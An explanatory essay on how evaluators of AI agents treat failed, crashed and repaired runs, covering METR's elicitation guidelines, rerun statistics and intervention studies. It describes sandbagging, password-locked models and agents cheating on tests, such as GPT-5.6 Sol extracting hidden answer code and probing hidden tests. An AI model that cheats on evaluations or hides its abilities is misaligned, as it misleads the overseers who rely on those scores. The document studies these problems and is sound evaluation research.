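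Suppose one machine stalls, its team restarts it without having helped it, and it then runs perfectly. Another needs help with six steps before its team restarts it, and then also runs perfectly. Both lose five points, although the second machine was far less reliable on its first attempt. A team that has already decided to restart can also keep helping the machine without losing more points, and find out whether the later steps work before restarting.

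The rule, which deducts five points for a second chance, makes sense if the organisers want to see whether a machine can complete one clean run. But it discards the evidence they would need to find out how often the machine needs help, and it rewards teams for knowing which run to abandon.

### How much should help cost?

The best argument for allowing help with a penalty is that the organisers learn more. A robot that falls at the door and gets a reset may still show whether it can turn a valve, whereas a system that stopped in the AI Cyber Challenge produced no more results. The organisers of RoboCup's rescue league make this argument. They allow resets so that every team has some measurable success, with a two-minute penalty for each reset (RoboCup, 2025).

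RoboCup (2026) gives robots 20 minutes of operation, long enough for a capable robot to repeat a task many times. A two-minute penalty would take a tenth of that time, while the ten-minute penalty in the Robotics Challenge took a sixth of the hour. It would also damage the measurement less, because a robot that loses a few repetitions still leaves a record of how reliably it performs the task. In the Robotics Challenge, a robot faced each task once per run, so losing ten minutes could prevent it from reaching the stairs.

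The method's weakness is that the penalty's size can decide who wins. In an invented example, two robots have an hour for eight tasks. The steady robot takes 8.5 minutes per task and never falls. The fast robot takes six minutes per task but needs a reset after falling on its third and fifth tasks. It falls at the start of each, so it has no work to repeat.

| Price of a reset (invented example) | Steady robot | Fast robot | Winner |
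|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 7 tasks in 59.5 minutes | 8 tasks in 52 minutes | Fast |
| 5 minutes | 7 tasks in 59.5 minutes | 8 tasks in 58 minutes | Fast |
| 10 minutes | 7 tasks in 59.5 minutes | 6 tasks in 56 minutes | Steady |
| No resets allowed | 7 tasks in 59.5 minutes | 2 tasks in 12 minutes | Steady |

Each robot behaves the same way in every row. With a ten-minute penalty per intervention, the fast robot loses 20 minutes and has 40 left, enough for six tasks. If the organisers break ties by time, the winner changes at a penalty of 8.75 minutes, because both robots would then complete seven tasks in 59.5 minutes.

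Either ranking can be right, depending on where the robot will work. The fast robot is more useful in a warehouse where a worker can lift a fallen robot in two minutes, and the steady one is more useful in a radioactive building that nobody can enter. Organisers should therefore base the penalty for help on how slow or difficult that help would be where people will use the machine. DARPA tried to do this with its story about a second robot, which gives critics something definite to dispute, such as whether a replacement could really arrive in ten minutes. Student contests that just deduct points don't tie the penalty to conditions of use. STEM Forward's *2024 Handbook* (2024) deducts two points for each intervention, while the Purdue Engineering Student Council deducts one point for each step that needs a touch, up to 15 points per run, after which further help carries no penalty.

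Even a well-chosen penalty for help suits only one kind of use, so a buyer with different costs needs to know how much help each machine received. DARPA's 2015 standings list only points and times. A robot that worked for 50 minutes looks the same as one that worked for 40 and received a 10-minute penalty for a reset. If organisers also publish the number of resets, as some real-world trials of agents do with interventions, readers can apply their own penalty.

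## When may an evaluator of dangerous capabilities repair a failed run?

Contest organisers limit help because teams would use it to raise their scores, but in a test for dangerous capabilities, the developer may prefer a low score. A company about to release a model would like to show that the model cannot, for example, break into a network and take over its computers, because a high score could oblige the company to delay the release or add safeguards. If the agent failed only because its scaffold cut off half of the instructions, the low score is falsely reassuring, because anyone who later repaired the scaffold might have a dangerous agent.

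Evaluators in this field therefore try to measure reachable capability, and they repair some failed runs to do so. METR first set out this approach in its March 2024 guidelines for evaluating autonomous agents. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". It had not yet run a full evaluation this way or tested whether its categories of failure behave as it expected.

### Why a score can be too low

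An agent that fails a task might still be able to do it with a different prompt or scaffold, or on another attempt, so a failure is weaker evidence about capability than a success. Elicitation reduces this uncertainty by improving the prompt and scaffold and allowing more attempts before the evaluator draws a conclusion.

METR worries about people who can change the model itself. Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, can train it further. The company's own staff can do the same, and so can anyone with the equipment if the company publishes the weights. Ordinary users can't, but a popular model has many of them trying different prompts and tools, and it is hard to predict the limits of what they will find. Another concern is that the developer could train a model to fail the particular tasks in an evaluation while keeping most of the underlying ability.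 An evaluator who actively tries to improve the agent is harder to fool in this way.

No evaluator can do all the elicitation that others might do over the following years. METR's solution is to do some basic elicitation, look at the failures that remain, and treat each one according to how easily more work would fix it. Repairing a failed run stands in for elicitation that someone else could later do with little effort.

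### How the procedure works

The evaluator should start with the best-performing version of the model and scaffold available. At a minimum, METR wants a model with some training in following instructions and using tools, and a scaffold that lets the model reason in writing, use a command line and handle tasks too long for its memory.

Next, the evaluator runs this agent on the development set, identifies the most important causes of failure and works on them. The evaluator stops once every spurious failure has a remedy and they have either dealt with all the major types of failure, or dealt with the five biggest and found that new types keep appearing.

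Only then does the agent attempt the test set. The evaluator reads the runs that fell short and sorts the failures into three categories.

| Category | What defines it | Examples | Treatment on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | An easy fix exists and would work on almost any task | A bug cuts off the instructions; the agent stops because it wrongly assumes it cannot use the internet | Repair |
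| Real | No obvious fix exists | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept; it struggles to use information from earlier in the run | Let the failure stand |
| Tradeoff | An easy fix exists for this task but might do harm on others | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens; its browser misreads certain websites | Repair if the evaluator chose this course on the development set, otherwise let the failure stand |

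When a failure is spurious, METR allows the evaluator to fix the cause and rerun the task, work around the problem and let the agent continue from that point, or count the run as a success. METR leaves the choice open, but the three options produce quite different evidence.

Fixing the problem and rerunning gives the best evidence but takes the most time and compute, especially if the run lasts days. Repairing and continuing takes less, but the result mixes two versions of the system. Counting the run as a success takes no further work, but it credits the agent with steps it never completed. If an agent stopped at the third of twenty steps because of a formatting error, the evaluator has seen it do two steps and assumed the other eighteen. That assumption is reasonable if the agent has completed similar work elsewhere, but otherwise it is little more than a guess.

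The evaluator should make an honest effort to fix real failures on the development set, by training the model or improving its scaffold, and then leave them alone on the test set. If an agent misunderstands how an encryption scheme works and the evaluator corrects the mistake during a test run, the evaluator has done the difficult part of the task. The evaluator could keep correcting mistakes until the agent passed every test with the evaluator's knowledge. An improvement made on the development set can raise the test score only if it works on unfamiliar tasks, so it is better evidence of what the model could achieve.

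The same reasoning explains how METR treats missing knowledge. A failure is spurious if it happens because the model does not know today's date or how its own tools work, since one paragraph at the top of every prompt would supply that information. The failure is real if the model lacks a fact that matters only for one task, because supplying the fact would be a hint.

### Safeguards against a convenient result

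This procedure gives evaluators a lot of freedom, which a company testing its own model has a reason to misuse. METR asks for a written summary of what happened, and why, in every run that counts as a failure. An outside reviewer can then read the transcripts (step-by-step records of what the agent did) and check that each failure was real or a tradeoff, and that the evaluators had a good reason for not fixing it. For example, that kind of failure may not have appeared on the development set, or the evaluators may have tried to fix it there without success.

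Under METR's rule on reruns, evaluators may use their discretion to raise a score but should not use it to lower one. METR regards a significantly lower score after reruns or exclusions as evidence of gaming, whereas in a prize contest a significantly higher score would be suspicious.

A score can also be too high for spurious reasons, such as when the model saw the solution in training or a faulty scoring program accepted a wrong answer. METR sets a stricter standard for correcting these cases, since a company could otherwise explain away every alarming success. Evaluators should have specific evidence, such as long passages copied from a known solution, before they discount a task as memorised. They should alter and rerun a task only if it or the agent has a clear bug, or if a new attempt by a person shows that the task is much easier than they had thought.

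To check the whole procedure, evaluators should apply it to a reference model whose abilities they already know, such as GPT-4, and see whether the score is plausible. METR also suggests a more demanding, optional check with a "password-locked" model, which is trained to act as if it were weak unless the prompt contains a password. If the elicitation is good enough, the model should score as well without the password as with it.

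Finally, the evaluators state that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically. Ideally, another team later tests this claim by trying to find one.

In a companion protocol, METR considers sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. METR gives a fairly low priority to preventing it with secret test tasks, because a company can get a low score without seeing the tasks. Most models come out of training as helpful assistants that are poorly prepared to work alone for long periods, so the company can simply put little effort into elicitation. Somebody therefore has to verify the elicitation, whether or not the tasks are secret.

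### Three hard cases

An agent asked to build a phishing website, one of the tasks in METR's collection, may refuse on ethical grounds. METR classes such a refusal as spurious because a small amount of further training would probably remove it. This is convincing if the danger is a thief who has the model's weights and could do that training. The refusal does obstruct a criminal who can reach the model only through the company's website, but then it is evidence about the company's safeguards, which the company can test separately. The best treatment is to rerun the task with a version of the model that does not refuse, rather than count the refusal as a success and credit the agent with a website it never began.

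In another run, an agent submits a faulty program without testing it, although it has most of its tokens left. METR calls this failure spurious too. The scaffold can display the remaining budget and remind the agent to check its work, which would help on nearly every task. But on the rerun the agent might check, find nothing wrong and submit the same program. The rerun would then have exposed a real failure to recognise the error, which should stand. Evaluators who count repaired failures as successes without rerunning them risk missing such failures. The reminder should also be as general as "check your answer", because "check line 40" would reveal where the error is.

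The last case is a browser that displays most websites correctly but drops an important table from one of them. METR would treat this as an ordinary bug if the browser failed everywhere, but it treats repairing a failure on a single site as a tradeoff, because the next task may depend on another site with a different peculiarity. An evaluator who fixes each problem as it comes up is fitting the agent to the test.

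Whether an evaluator may repair a failed run depends partly on who might misuse the agent. Someone who wants to attack one bank's customers needs the browser to work on one site and will repair the browser if it fails there, so an evaluator testing for that threat should make the same repair. METR lists a website's block on programs as a fault in the task if human testers did not face the block. That is sensible in a test of research or reasoning, but a test of whether agents can make money online should keep the block, for the same reason that it should keep a CAPTCHA.

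### Objections and METR's replies

One objection is that the categories depend on judgement, since almost any failure looks easy to fix to an optimistic engineer. METR offers tests for failures that come from a model's habits. If such a failure is spurious, an attentive person with no special expertise should be able to notice and correct it, and a model such as GPT-4 should be able to learn to identify it reliably. The failure should also recur in the same direction. For example, an agent that always gives up with tokens to spare has a bad habit that an instruction might fix. But if an agent sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates how many tokens a method will use, METR classes the failure as real because it comes from poor judgement.

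These tests help, but they leave room for disagreement, and a few disputed runs can matter a great deal. METR's protocol groups tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person, with each level covering times four times as long as the one before. The evaluator adds up the agent's success rates on the levels to get a total, *L*, and converts it into a "horizon" in hours:

horizon = 4^L / 60

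In an invented example, an agent succeeds on all tasks at the lowest level, 90% at the next, 60% at the third, 20% at the fourth, where tasks take one to four hours, and none of the longer ones. Its total is 2.7 and its horizon is 42 minutes. If the evaluator decides that half of all runs at the one-to-four-hour level failed for spurious reasons and counts them as successes, the total rises to 3.2 and the horizon to 84 minutes. Each full point multiplies the horizon by four, so an extra half point at any level doubles it. The decision also moves the horizon past one hour. METR suggested, as a very conservative bound, that a model with a horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe.

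A related objection is that the method can overstate what a model can do if evaluators wrongly call failures spurious. METR lists this among the weaknesses of its own guidelines. It also notes that the method can understate what a model can do, because some limitations that would be easy to remove never show up as a particular failure, so nobody repairs them. For example, no single failure would reveal that a technique could make the model reason a little better at every step.

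METR defends erring on the side of overestimating capabilities on the grounds that its protocol was meant as an early warning. When a model crosses a threshold, the right response will often be to pause and build better tests, and expensive precautions can wait for the results. If a false alarm causes a month's delay and a missed danger might be catastrophic, it is reasonable to accept some false alarms. This defence does not apply to measurements of unaided performance, which generous repairs would make misleading.

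Elicitation also has no natural end point. METR's practical test is whether another team could rapidly and predictably improve the result. It designed its protocol for a small team with about a month and a few million dollars, and considers a month of unsuccessful effort "moderately good evidence" that nobody else will make huge gains without a large effort. It admits that the team may have missed a simple trick, and that progress elsewhere in the field may later make an expensive improvement cheap. The second limit is more serious for a company that publishes its model's weights, because it cannot withdraw the model when better scaffolds appear.

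### When the time ran out: o1 in 2024

Six months after publishing its guidelines, METR ran into this problem. It had about ten days to test o1-preview and o1-mini, OpenAI's first models to reason at length before answering. METR found that they did not exceed the best public model it had tested, but it could not confidently set an upper bound on their capabilities. The models reasoned and planned well, and a few days of work on the scaffold had substantially improved their performance. When METR's access ended, many of the remaining failures still looked fixable.

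The models' scores were unremarkable but still rising when the evaluator stopped work, so it is hard to tell where they would have levelled off. Other developers later built scaffolds that made o1-preview considerably better at programming, as the argument for elicitation would lead one to expect.

A METR researcher explained in an online discussion that METR used the term "spurious" broadly, and that in experiments with previous models a small amount of effort had fixed about half of the problems in that category. If an evaluator labels 60 of 100 failures spurious and counts them all as successes, then at that rough rate a small repair could not have produced about 30 of those successes. Counting none of them may create an equally large error in the other direction. The evaluator would have to rerun the tasks to find out which failures a repair would turn into successes, and METR had run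 out of time to do that.

The American and British governments' AI safety institutes (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) jointly tested a version of the full o1 before its release in December 2024. They too gave agents software and AI development tasks, and their report has separate sections on the further work these tests needed.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

METR's more recent evaluations follow the purpose of its guidelines more closely than their exact wording. METR now estimates an agent's "time horizon" by fitting a curve to the agent's successes and failures. The time horizon is how long a skilled person needs to do tasks at which the agent succeeds half of the time.

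In November 2025 METR spent two weeks testing OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. On the ninth day, METR learned that a bug might have affected the version it was testing and that it should ideally run the evaluations again. METR obtained its main results after that notice. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days after the notice, which shows how little time may remain for a rerun even if everyone agrees it is necessary.

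METR then read many of the failed runs of an earlier version by hand. Some failures seemed genuine, but others were spurious because the tasks had ambiguous instructions or assumed abilities that the agent's scaffold did not provide. METR identified seven faulty tasks. It also looked for successes achieved by cheating. An automatic monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs, and METR's staff confirmed cheating in 14 of them and marked those as failures. The estimated time horizon depends on which tasks METR judged faulty and which successes it judged to be cheating.

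| Treatment of cheating | All tasks | Without the seven faulty tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 2 h 42 min | 3 h 28 min |
| Counts as success | about 3 h 50 min | about 5 h 15 min |

The highest figure is almost twice the lowest. METR kept the lowest as its main estimate and reported the others as checks, because it judged that none of them would change its conclusion about risk. This departs from the 2024 guidelines, under which evaluators should fix every spurious failure on the test set.

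The departure is reasonable because METR had looked for faults only in failed runs, which it called "a highly biased procedure". This search would miss tasks whose faults helped the agent succeed. Removing the seven tasks also raised the estimate for the older model, GPT-5, by about the same 28%, so correcting only the new model's score would have overstated its improvement over GPT-5.

Two months later, METR (2026) repaired the test itself by removing 15 tasks, revising 53 and adding 73, and then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The tasks it removed or revised generally had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or easy ways to cheat. Repairing the test for all models at once avoids the bias of repairing it for one, but the new results are no longer directly comparable with earlier ones. GPT-5's estimate rose by 55% and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, mostly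 because of the different tasks and random variation.

METR had also moved to the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, Inspect, and compared it with its own older software on the same tasks. GPT-4o's time horizon fell from 9.2 minutes with the old software to 6.0 with the new, and the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78. METR found a statistically significant difference in task-by-task scores for both models, and concluded that the old scaffold had probably brought out slightly better performance. Nothing had crashed, and reading failed runs one at a time would probably not have revealed the loss. METR had warned about this kind of underestimate in 2024.

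#### Cheating and tests that are too easy

By the summer of 2026, the largest uncertainty was about successful runs, because the model might have cheated. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it used intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests.

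| Treatment of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | more than 270 hours | beyond the reliable range of the test |

METR's standard practice is to count cheating as failure, but it did not regard any of these numbers as a robust measurement. Spurious failures pose a similar problem. Scoring a cheating run as either a failure or a success requires an assumption about whether the agent could have done the task honestly. Discarding the run avoids that assumption, but here it left no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. Evaluators could instead close the loophole and let the agent try again, much as they would fix and rerun a spurious failure. That would take time, and an agent that is good at finding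 loopholes may find another.

METR concluded that the model was not significantly ahead of its rivals, based on other evidence, including the long-term trend and benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. The final judgement about risk therefore rested largely on information from outside the test.

Careful repair is also of limited use if the tasks are too easy. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not set an upper bound on its capabilities. METR had reached the same conclusion about o1-preview in 2024, but because it needed more time to repair failures rather than harder tasks. Most of Mythos 5's failures that METR described were ones an evaluator should not repair, such as misreading subtle instructions and choosing poorly which measures of success to pursue.

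For the next version, Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It ran a few of its own tests during ten business days of access. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

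#### Refusals, official requirements and disclosure

Evaluators now try to deal with refusals before the test begins. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI assured METR that it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities and had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR did not independently verify these statements. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided both the final model and a version it called "railfree", presumably one without the usual refusals. Dealing with refusals beforehand is better than deciding afterwards what a refused run would have achieved, because the evaluator can watch the agent attempt the task.

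Official requirements concern the general level of effort more than individual runs, so evaluators still have to decide which failed runs to repair. The clearest example is the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025 to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter commit to using state-of-the-art elicitation when they test for the most serious risks, and to matching the elicitation that the relevant malicious users could achieve. A company worried about amateurs could therefore stop earlier than one worried about a well-funded criminal group.

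Governments also influence practice through joint testing and software such as Inspect. The American institute that worked with its British counterpart on o1 became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025.

METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max contains much of what a reader needs to disagree with it: the number of suspicious runs, the number that METR's staff confirmed, and the estimate under each treatment. Shorter summaries, such as those in companies' system cards for new models, have less room for these details. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 includes a summary by METR, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text.

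OpenAI's legal and communications staff likewise had to approve METR's reports on both OpenAI models. METR says that it did not change its conclusions as a result, and that the informal purpose of the review was to protect confidential information. But it also notes that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and that readers should not treat the evaluations as robust formal oversight. Under these agreements, the outsider handles failed runs and the developer reviews what may be published about them, whereas METR's 2024 scheme has an outsider check how the developer handled them.

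## How much can restarts and repairs change a score?

Evaluators can rerun a crashed attempt to correct for an accident. If they also rerun ordinary failures, they give the agent extra tries, which raises its score even though the agent is no better. In practice, it can be hard to tell a crash from an ordinary failure.

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks. Random crashes in the test equipment end 10% of its runs, and it succeeds on 40% of the runs it finishes. On the first pass, 100 runs crash, 360 succeed and 540 fail. The score then depends on which runs the evaluator repeats.

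| What the evaluator does | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Counts crashes as failures | 0.9 × 0.4 | 36% |
| Reruns only the crashes, until they finish | 0.36 + 0.1 × 0.4 | 40% |
| Also mistakes a fifth of genuine failures for crashes and reruns them once | 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 44.8% |
| Reruns the crashes, then every failure once | 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 | 64% |

Rerunning the 100 crashed tasks adds 40 successes and 60 failures, for totals of 400 and 600. If the evaluator mistakes a fifth of the 600 failures for crashes and reruns those 120 tasks, 48 succeed. If the evaluator reruns all 600, 240 succeed.

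The agent's own success rate is 40%. The 36% fairly describes a product that crashes as often in use as it did in the evaluation and that nobody restarts. Even the 64% is accurate if the evaluator presents it as the score for up to two attempts. But the 44.8% does not describe any system or rule, because it depends on one evaluator's mistakes.

If an agent's success rate is *p* and the evaluator wrongly reruns a share *m* of its failures, the score rises by *m* × *p* × (1 − *p*). With *m* at one fifth, an agent at 50% gains 5 points and an agent at 90% gains 1.8, so the gap between them narrows from 40 points to 36.8.

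### Telling crashes from failures

Evaluators often have to decide whether a run failed because of the agent or because of the equipment it ran on. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on making programs run faster, lists 768 scored runs for eight agents. Another 349 runs went unscored, mostly because the connection to the model failed or the equipment cancelled the run. The benchmark's rules, set in advance, count running out of memory or time as the agent's own failure.

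*InfraBench* (2026), a test of agents that maintain computer systems, allows a retry without penalty if a fault occurs before the agent starts work. Later faults count against the agent, and an agent that damages its environment so badly that the grading software cannot run gets zero. Otherwise, an agent could get a second attempt by breaking its environment. The rule is easy to apply, but it also penalizes the agent for faults it didn't cause, such as a network failure an hour into the run.

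Scoring software can count infrastructure faults against an agent while leaving out the agent's own failures. *Rollout Cards* (2026) examines the code behind SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix reported problems in real software. The code counts a task as failed if the container breaks, but removes it from the total if the agent submits no change. An agent that solved 40 of 100 tasks and submitted nothing on ten would therefore score 40 out of 90, or 44%, compared with 40% if it had submitted wrong answers on those ten.

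*Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) warns that retrying genuine failures would make a test measure the best of several attempts. It records how many attempts each result took and reports scores with and without infrastructure retries. In the example above, those scores would be about 40% and 36%, so a reader could see that infrastructure failures accounted for the difference.

### What another attempt is worth

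An agent with success rate *p* fails *k* independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. Its chance of succeeding at least once is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

Researchers call this pass@k. At a 40% success rate it is 64% for two attempts, 78% for three and 92% for five.

The formula holds for one task, but applying it to an average over tasks that differ in difficulty overstates the benefit of retrying, sometimes badly. If an agent always solves 40 of 100 tasks and never solves the other 60, its average is 40% however often anyone reruns the failures. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives a less extreme example. An agent succeeds 20% of the time on one task, which makes up three quarters of the workload, and 80% of the time on another, which makes up the rest, so its average is 35%. Applying the formula to that average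 gives 58% for two attempts, but working out each task separately gives 0.75 × 0.36 + 0.25 × 0.96, or 51%.

Real agents show the same pattern. *ORAgentBench* (2026) ran a DeepSeek model three times on a set of planning and optimisation problems. In one group of 32 tasks, the model succeeded on 39.6% of attempts, about the same rate as in the example. It solved 56.3% of the tasks at least once in three attempts, far below the 78% that the formula gives. It solved seven tasks every time, eleven some of the time and fourteen never, so retries could help only with those eleven. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) found an even larger gap with ten runs on each of SWE-bench's 500 verified tasks. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks with one attempt and 52.9% with five, while the formula predicts 88% for five.

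The 64% in the opening table is therefore an upper limit for an agent that averages 40%. It is exact only if every task is equally hard for the agent.

If an agent has probability p of succeeding at a task, rerunning it once after a failure raises its expected score on that task by the chance of failing and then succeeding, which is p × (1 − p), or p − p². Since p² is the chance of succeeding twice in a row, the gain over the whole test is the single-attempt score minus the share of tasks on which two attempts both succeed. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a test on auditing tasks, publishes both figures for current models, so the gain can be calculated for them.

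| Model | One attempt succeeds | Two attempts both succeed | Implied score with one rerun per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 47% | 38% | 56% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 29% | 59% |
| Kimi K3 | 29% | 17% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% | 22% | 34% |

A generous rerun rule can change the ranking even if the evaluator applies it equally to every model. Grok 4.6 leads GPT-6 Astra on a single attempt but would probably fall behind if the evaluator reran every failure once. Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash are one point apart on a single attempt and would be about seven apart with the rerun. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 gain more because their results vary more between attempts.

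Evaluators can measure the value of retries without deciding which failures deserve one. They run every task the same number of times and calculate the share of all possible pairs of runs that include at least one success. If an agent succeeds on four of ten runs, 15 of the 45 possible pairs contain two failures, so its estimated chance of succeeding within two attempts is 30 out of 45, or 67%. Putting the observed 40% into the formula 1 − (1 − p)² gives 64%, which is slightly too low on average when there are only a few runs.

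Reporting only the best of several complete runs of the test also raises a score. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the same agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points over ten runs. One agent averaged 23.9%, with a best run of 26.4%. A team that reported only that run would gain 2.5 points over the average, about as much as many published improvements. *Async-RBench* (2026) rules this out by letting a rerun replace an attempt only if that attempt had a documented equipment fault, and by never choosing the best of several valid attempts.

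### When long runs crash more often

Some evaluators drop crashed runs and score the rest. This can inflate the score unless every run is equally likely to crash. Long runs have more time to crash, and long tasks are usually harder, so the dropped runs tend to be on harder tasks.

Suppose a run has a 5% risk of crashing each hour, and a test has fifty one-hour tasks and fifty eight-hour tasks. Without crashes, the agent succeeds on 80% of the one-hour tasks and 20% of the eight-hour tasks, so its true success rate is 50%. A one-hour run has a 95% chance of finishing without a crash, and an eight-hour run has a 0.95⁸, or 66%, chance.

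| Tasks | Runs expected to finish | Successes among them |
|---|---|---|
| Fifty one-hour tasks | 47.5 | 38.0 |
| Fifty eight-hour tasks | 33.2 | 6.6 |
| All tasks | 80.7 | 44.6 |

Dropping the crashes leaves 44.6 successes out of 80.7, or about 55%. That is about five points too high, because the crashes removed more hard tasks than easy ones. Counting the crashes as failures gives 44.6%, which is about five points too low. The evaluator can recover the true figure of 50% by scoring the short and long tasks separately and averaging the two results, 80% and 20%.

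Rerunning the crashed tasks until they finish also gives 50% here, but only because every attempt at a given task takes the same time. Suppose instead that half of the agent's attempts at one task succeed within an hour and the other half fail after eight. The one-hour attempts finish without crashing 95% of the time and the eight-hour attempts 66%. If the evaluator restarts after each crash until an attempt finishes, the expected score is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.66), or 59%, instead of 50%, even though the evaluator reran only genuine crashes. Rodionov had this bias in mind when he decided against replacing only the crashed games.

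The more runs are missing, the more a score could change. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), a paper on the command-line test Terminal-Bench, filters out about 27% of runs as infrastructure failures before analysing why agents fail. If an agent succeeded on half of the remaining runs, its success rate over all runs could be from 36.5% to 63.5%, depending on how the missing runs would have ended. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) lost only 11 of 2,073 runs in its additional experiments, which could change an overall score by about half a percentage point at most.

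Runs that hit a time limit need different treatment. *Benchmarks as Software* keeps them and grades the work the agent left, and 11.8% of them pass. Counting every timeout as a failure would miss those passes, while excluding timeouts would inflate slow agents' scores.

### Restarting and resuming

Resuming a run keeps the agent's progress and its mistakes, while restarting begins a new attempt. This matters because early choices shape the rest of a run. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two runs of the same agent on the same task often diverge within the first few percent of their text and then follow different strategies.

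In a hypothetical example, half of an agent's runs are on a sound approach by the midpoint and succeed 70% of the time. The other half are on a poor approach and succeed 10% of the time, so the average success rate is 40%. If runs crash at random at the midpoint, resuming every crashed run and restarting every crashed run both give 40% on average. Either rule is fair as long as the evaluator follows it without looking at the runs.

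An evaluator who reads the transcripts first can do better by resuming the crashed runs that were going well and restarting the rest. The resumed half then succeeds 70% of the time and the restarted half 40%, for an average of 55%. If a tenth of all runs crash, this raises the total score by 1.5 points. But if the team may also stop runs that haven't crashed at their midpoint and restart the ones going badly, the total score rises to 55% without anyone giving the agent a hint.

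When runs crash at random, resuming them also removes the bias against slow attempts, because those attempts still have to finish. But if the saved state contains the fault that caused the crash, the resumed run will crash again, and the evaluator must either restart it or make a repair.

### When steering makes an agent worse

Reruns only give an agent more attempts, while steering changes what happens during an attempt. To measure the effect of steering, evaluators need to know how the same run would have ended without it.

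Comparing the success rates of steered and unsteered runs usually gives the wrong estimate of steering's effect, because people tend to step in when a run is going badly. If steered runs succeed 30% of the time and the others 50%, steering looks harmful, even if it raised the steered runs' success rate from 20% to 30%.

Steering can also do real harm by disturbing a run that would have succeeded. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, set a small AI model to watch other agents and step in when it predicted failure. It either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. If *f* is the share of runs that would fail without help, *r* the share of those that intervention rescues, and *d* the share of would-be successes that it ruins, the success rate changes by:

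f × r − (1 − f) × d

Intervention therefore helps only if f is greater than d / (r + d). In a pilot on simulated household tasks, intervention rescued about 12% of failing runs and ruined about 56% of runs that would have succeeded. At those rates, it helps only if the agent fails more than 82% of the time. The agent failed about 89% of the time, so it benefited slightly. In the full test, the best statistically significant gain was 2.8 points. On a set of research questions, where agents usually succeeded, no form of intervention improved the average score. The score of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, fell from 64% to between 35% and 39%.

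The monitoring model was good at predicting failure, so poor detection does not explain the damage. Nearly all the damage came from interventions in the first two steps, when an agent that already had the right answer abandoned it and tried something else. These interventions gave the agent very little information, so a developer who could say what was wrong might rescue more runs and ruin fewer.

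Vasudev and colleagues also calculated how much mid-run intervention could raise scores on the research questions if it affected only runs that were going to fail. The gain was between 4.0 and 7.7 points, depending on the agent. Picking the better of two complete attempts would have raised scores more, by between 6.7 and 11.0 points.

### Letting chance decide when to intervene

In November 2026 a Stanford team published a way to measure the effect of intervention at particular steps. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, had their software assign an intervention with probability one half at every eligible step. Runs in trouble were then no more likely to get help than runs that were going well. The researchers define the effect of intervening after a given history *h* as:

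b(h) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | history h]

Here the history is everything recorded before the decision, Y(1) is the final outcome if someone intervenes at that step, Y(0) is the outcome if nobody does, and E stands for the average. Each run has only one of these outcomes, so the researchers estimate the average difference over many runs with similar histories.

The answer also depends on what happens later. If a reviewer will check an agent's next five actions anyway, checking this one may add little, because the reviewer can still catch the mistake. If nobody will check again, it may be worth much more. The researchers therefore estimate three effects:

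- the effect of intervening now if later interventions remain random;
- the effect of intervening now if nobody intervenes later;
- the gain from always intervening on one type of action and on nothing else, compared with never intervening.

The estimate with random later interventions needs the fewest assumptions, because it matches how the researchers collected the data and they know the intervention probabilities exactly. The other two estimates describe situations that the experiment did not directly create, so the researchers calculate them from the same data using a statistical model of how the effect varies with the history. If that model is wrong, these two estimates may be wrong too.

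The researchers applied the method to three existing tests. In one, tau-bench Retail, an agent handles customers' orders under a shop's policies. Before the agent used a tool, for example to cancel an order, a coin toss determined whether a stronger model, GPT-6 Luna, would review the action. The reviewer could approve the action, replace it or suggest a question for the customer. Reviewing either lookups or changes to records increased success for an agent running on the small model GPT-5 nano. For one running on Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing lookups had an average effect close to zero, but reviewing lookups of account details helped.

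The researchers then tested the estimates for GPT-5 nano directly by defining nine rules, such as reviewing every lookup of order details and nothing else, and running the agent 456 times under each. All nine rules increased success. The estimates from the original 2,280 randomised runs were also positive for all nine, with margins of error that overlapped those of the direct results. This is good evidence that the statistical model worked on this test.

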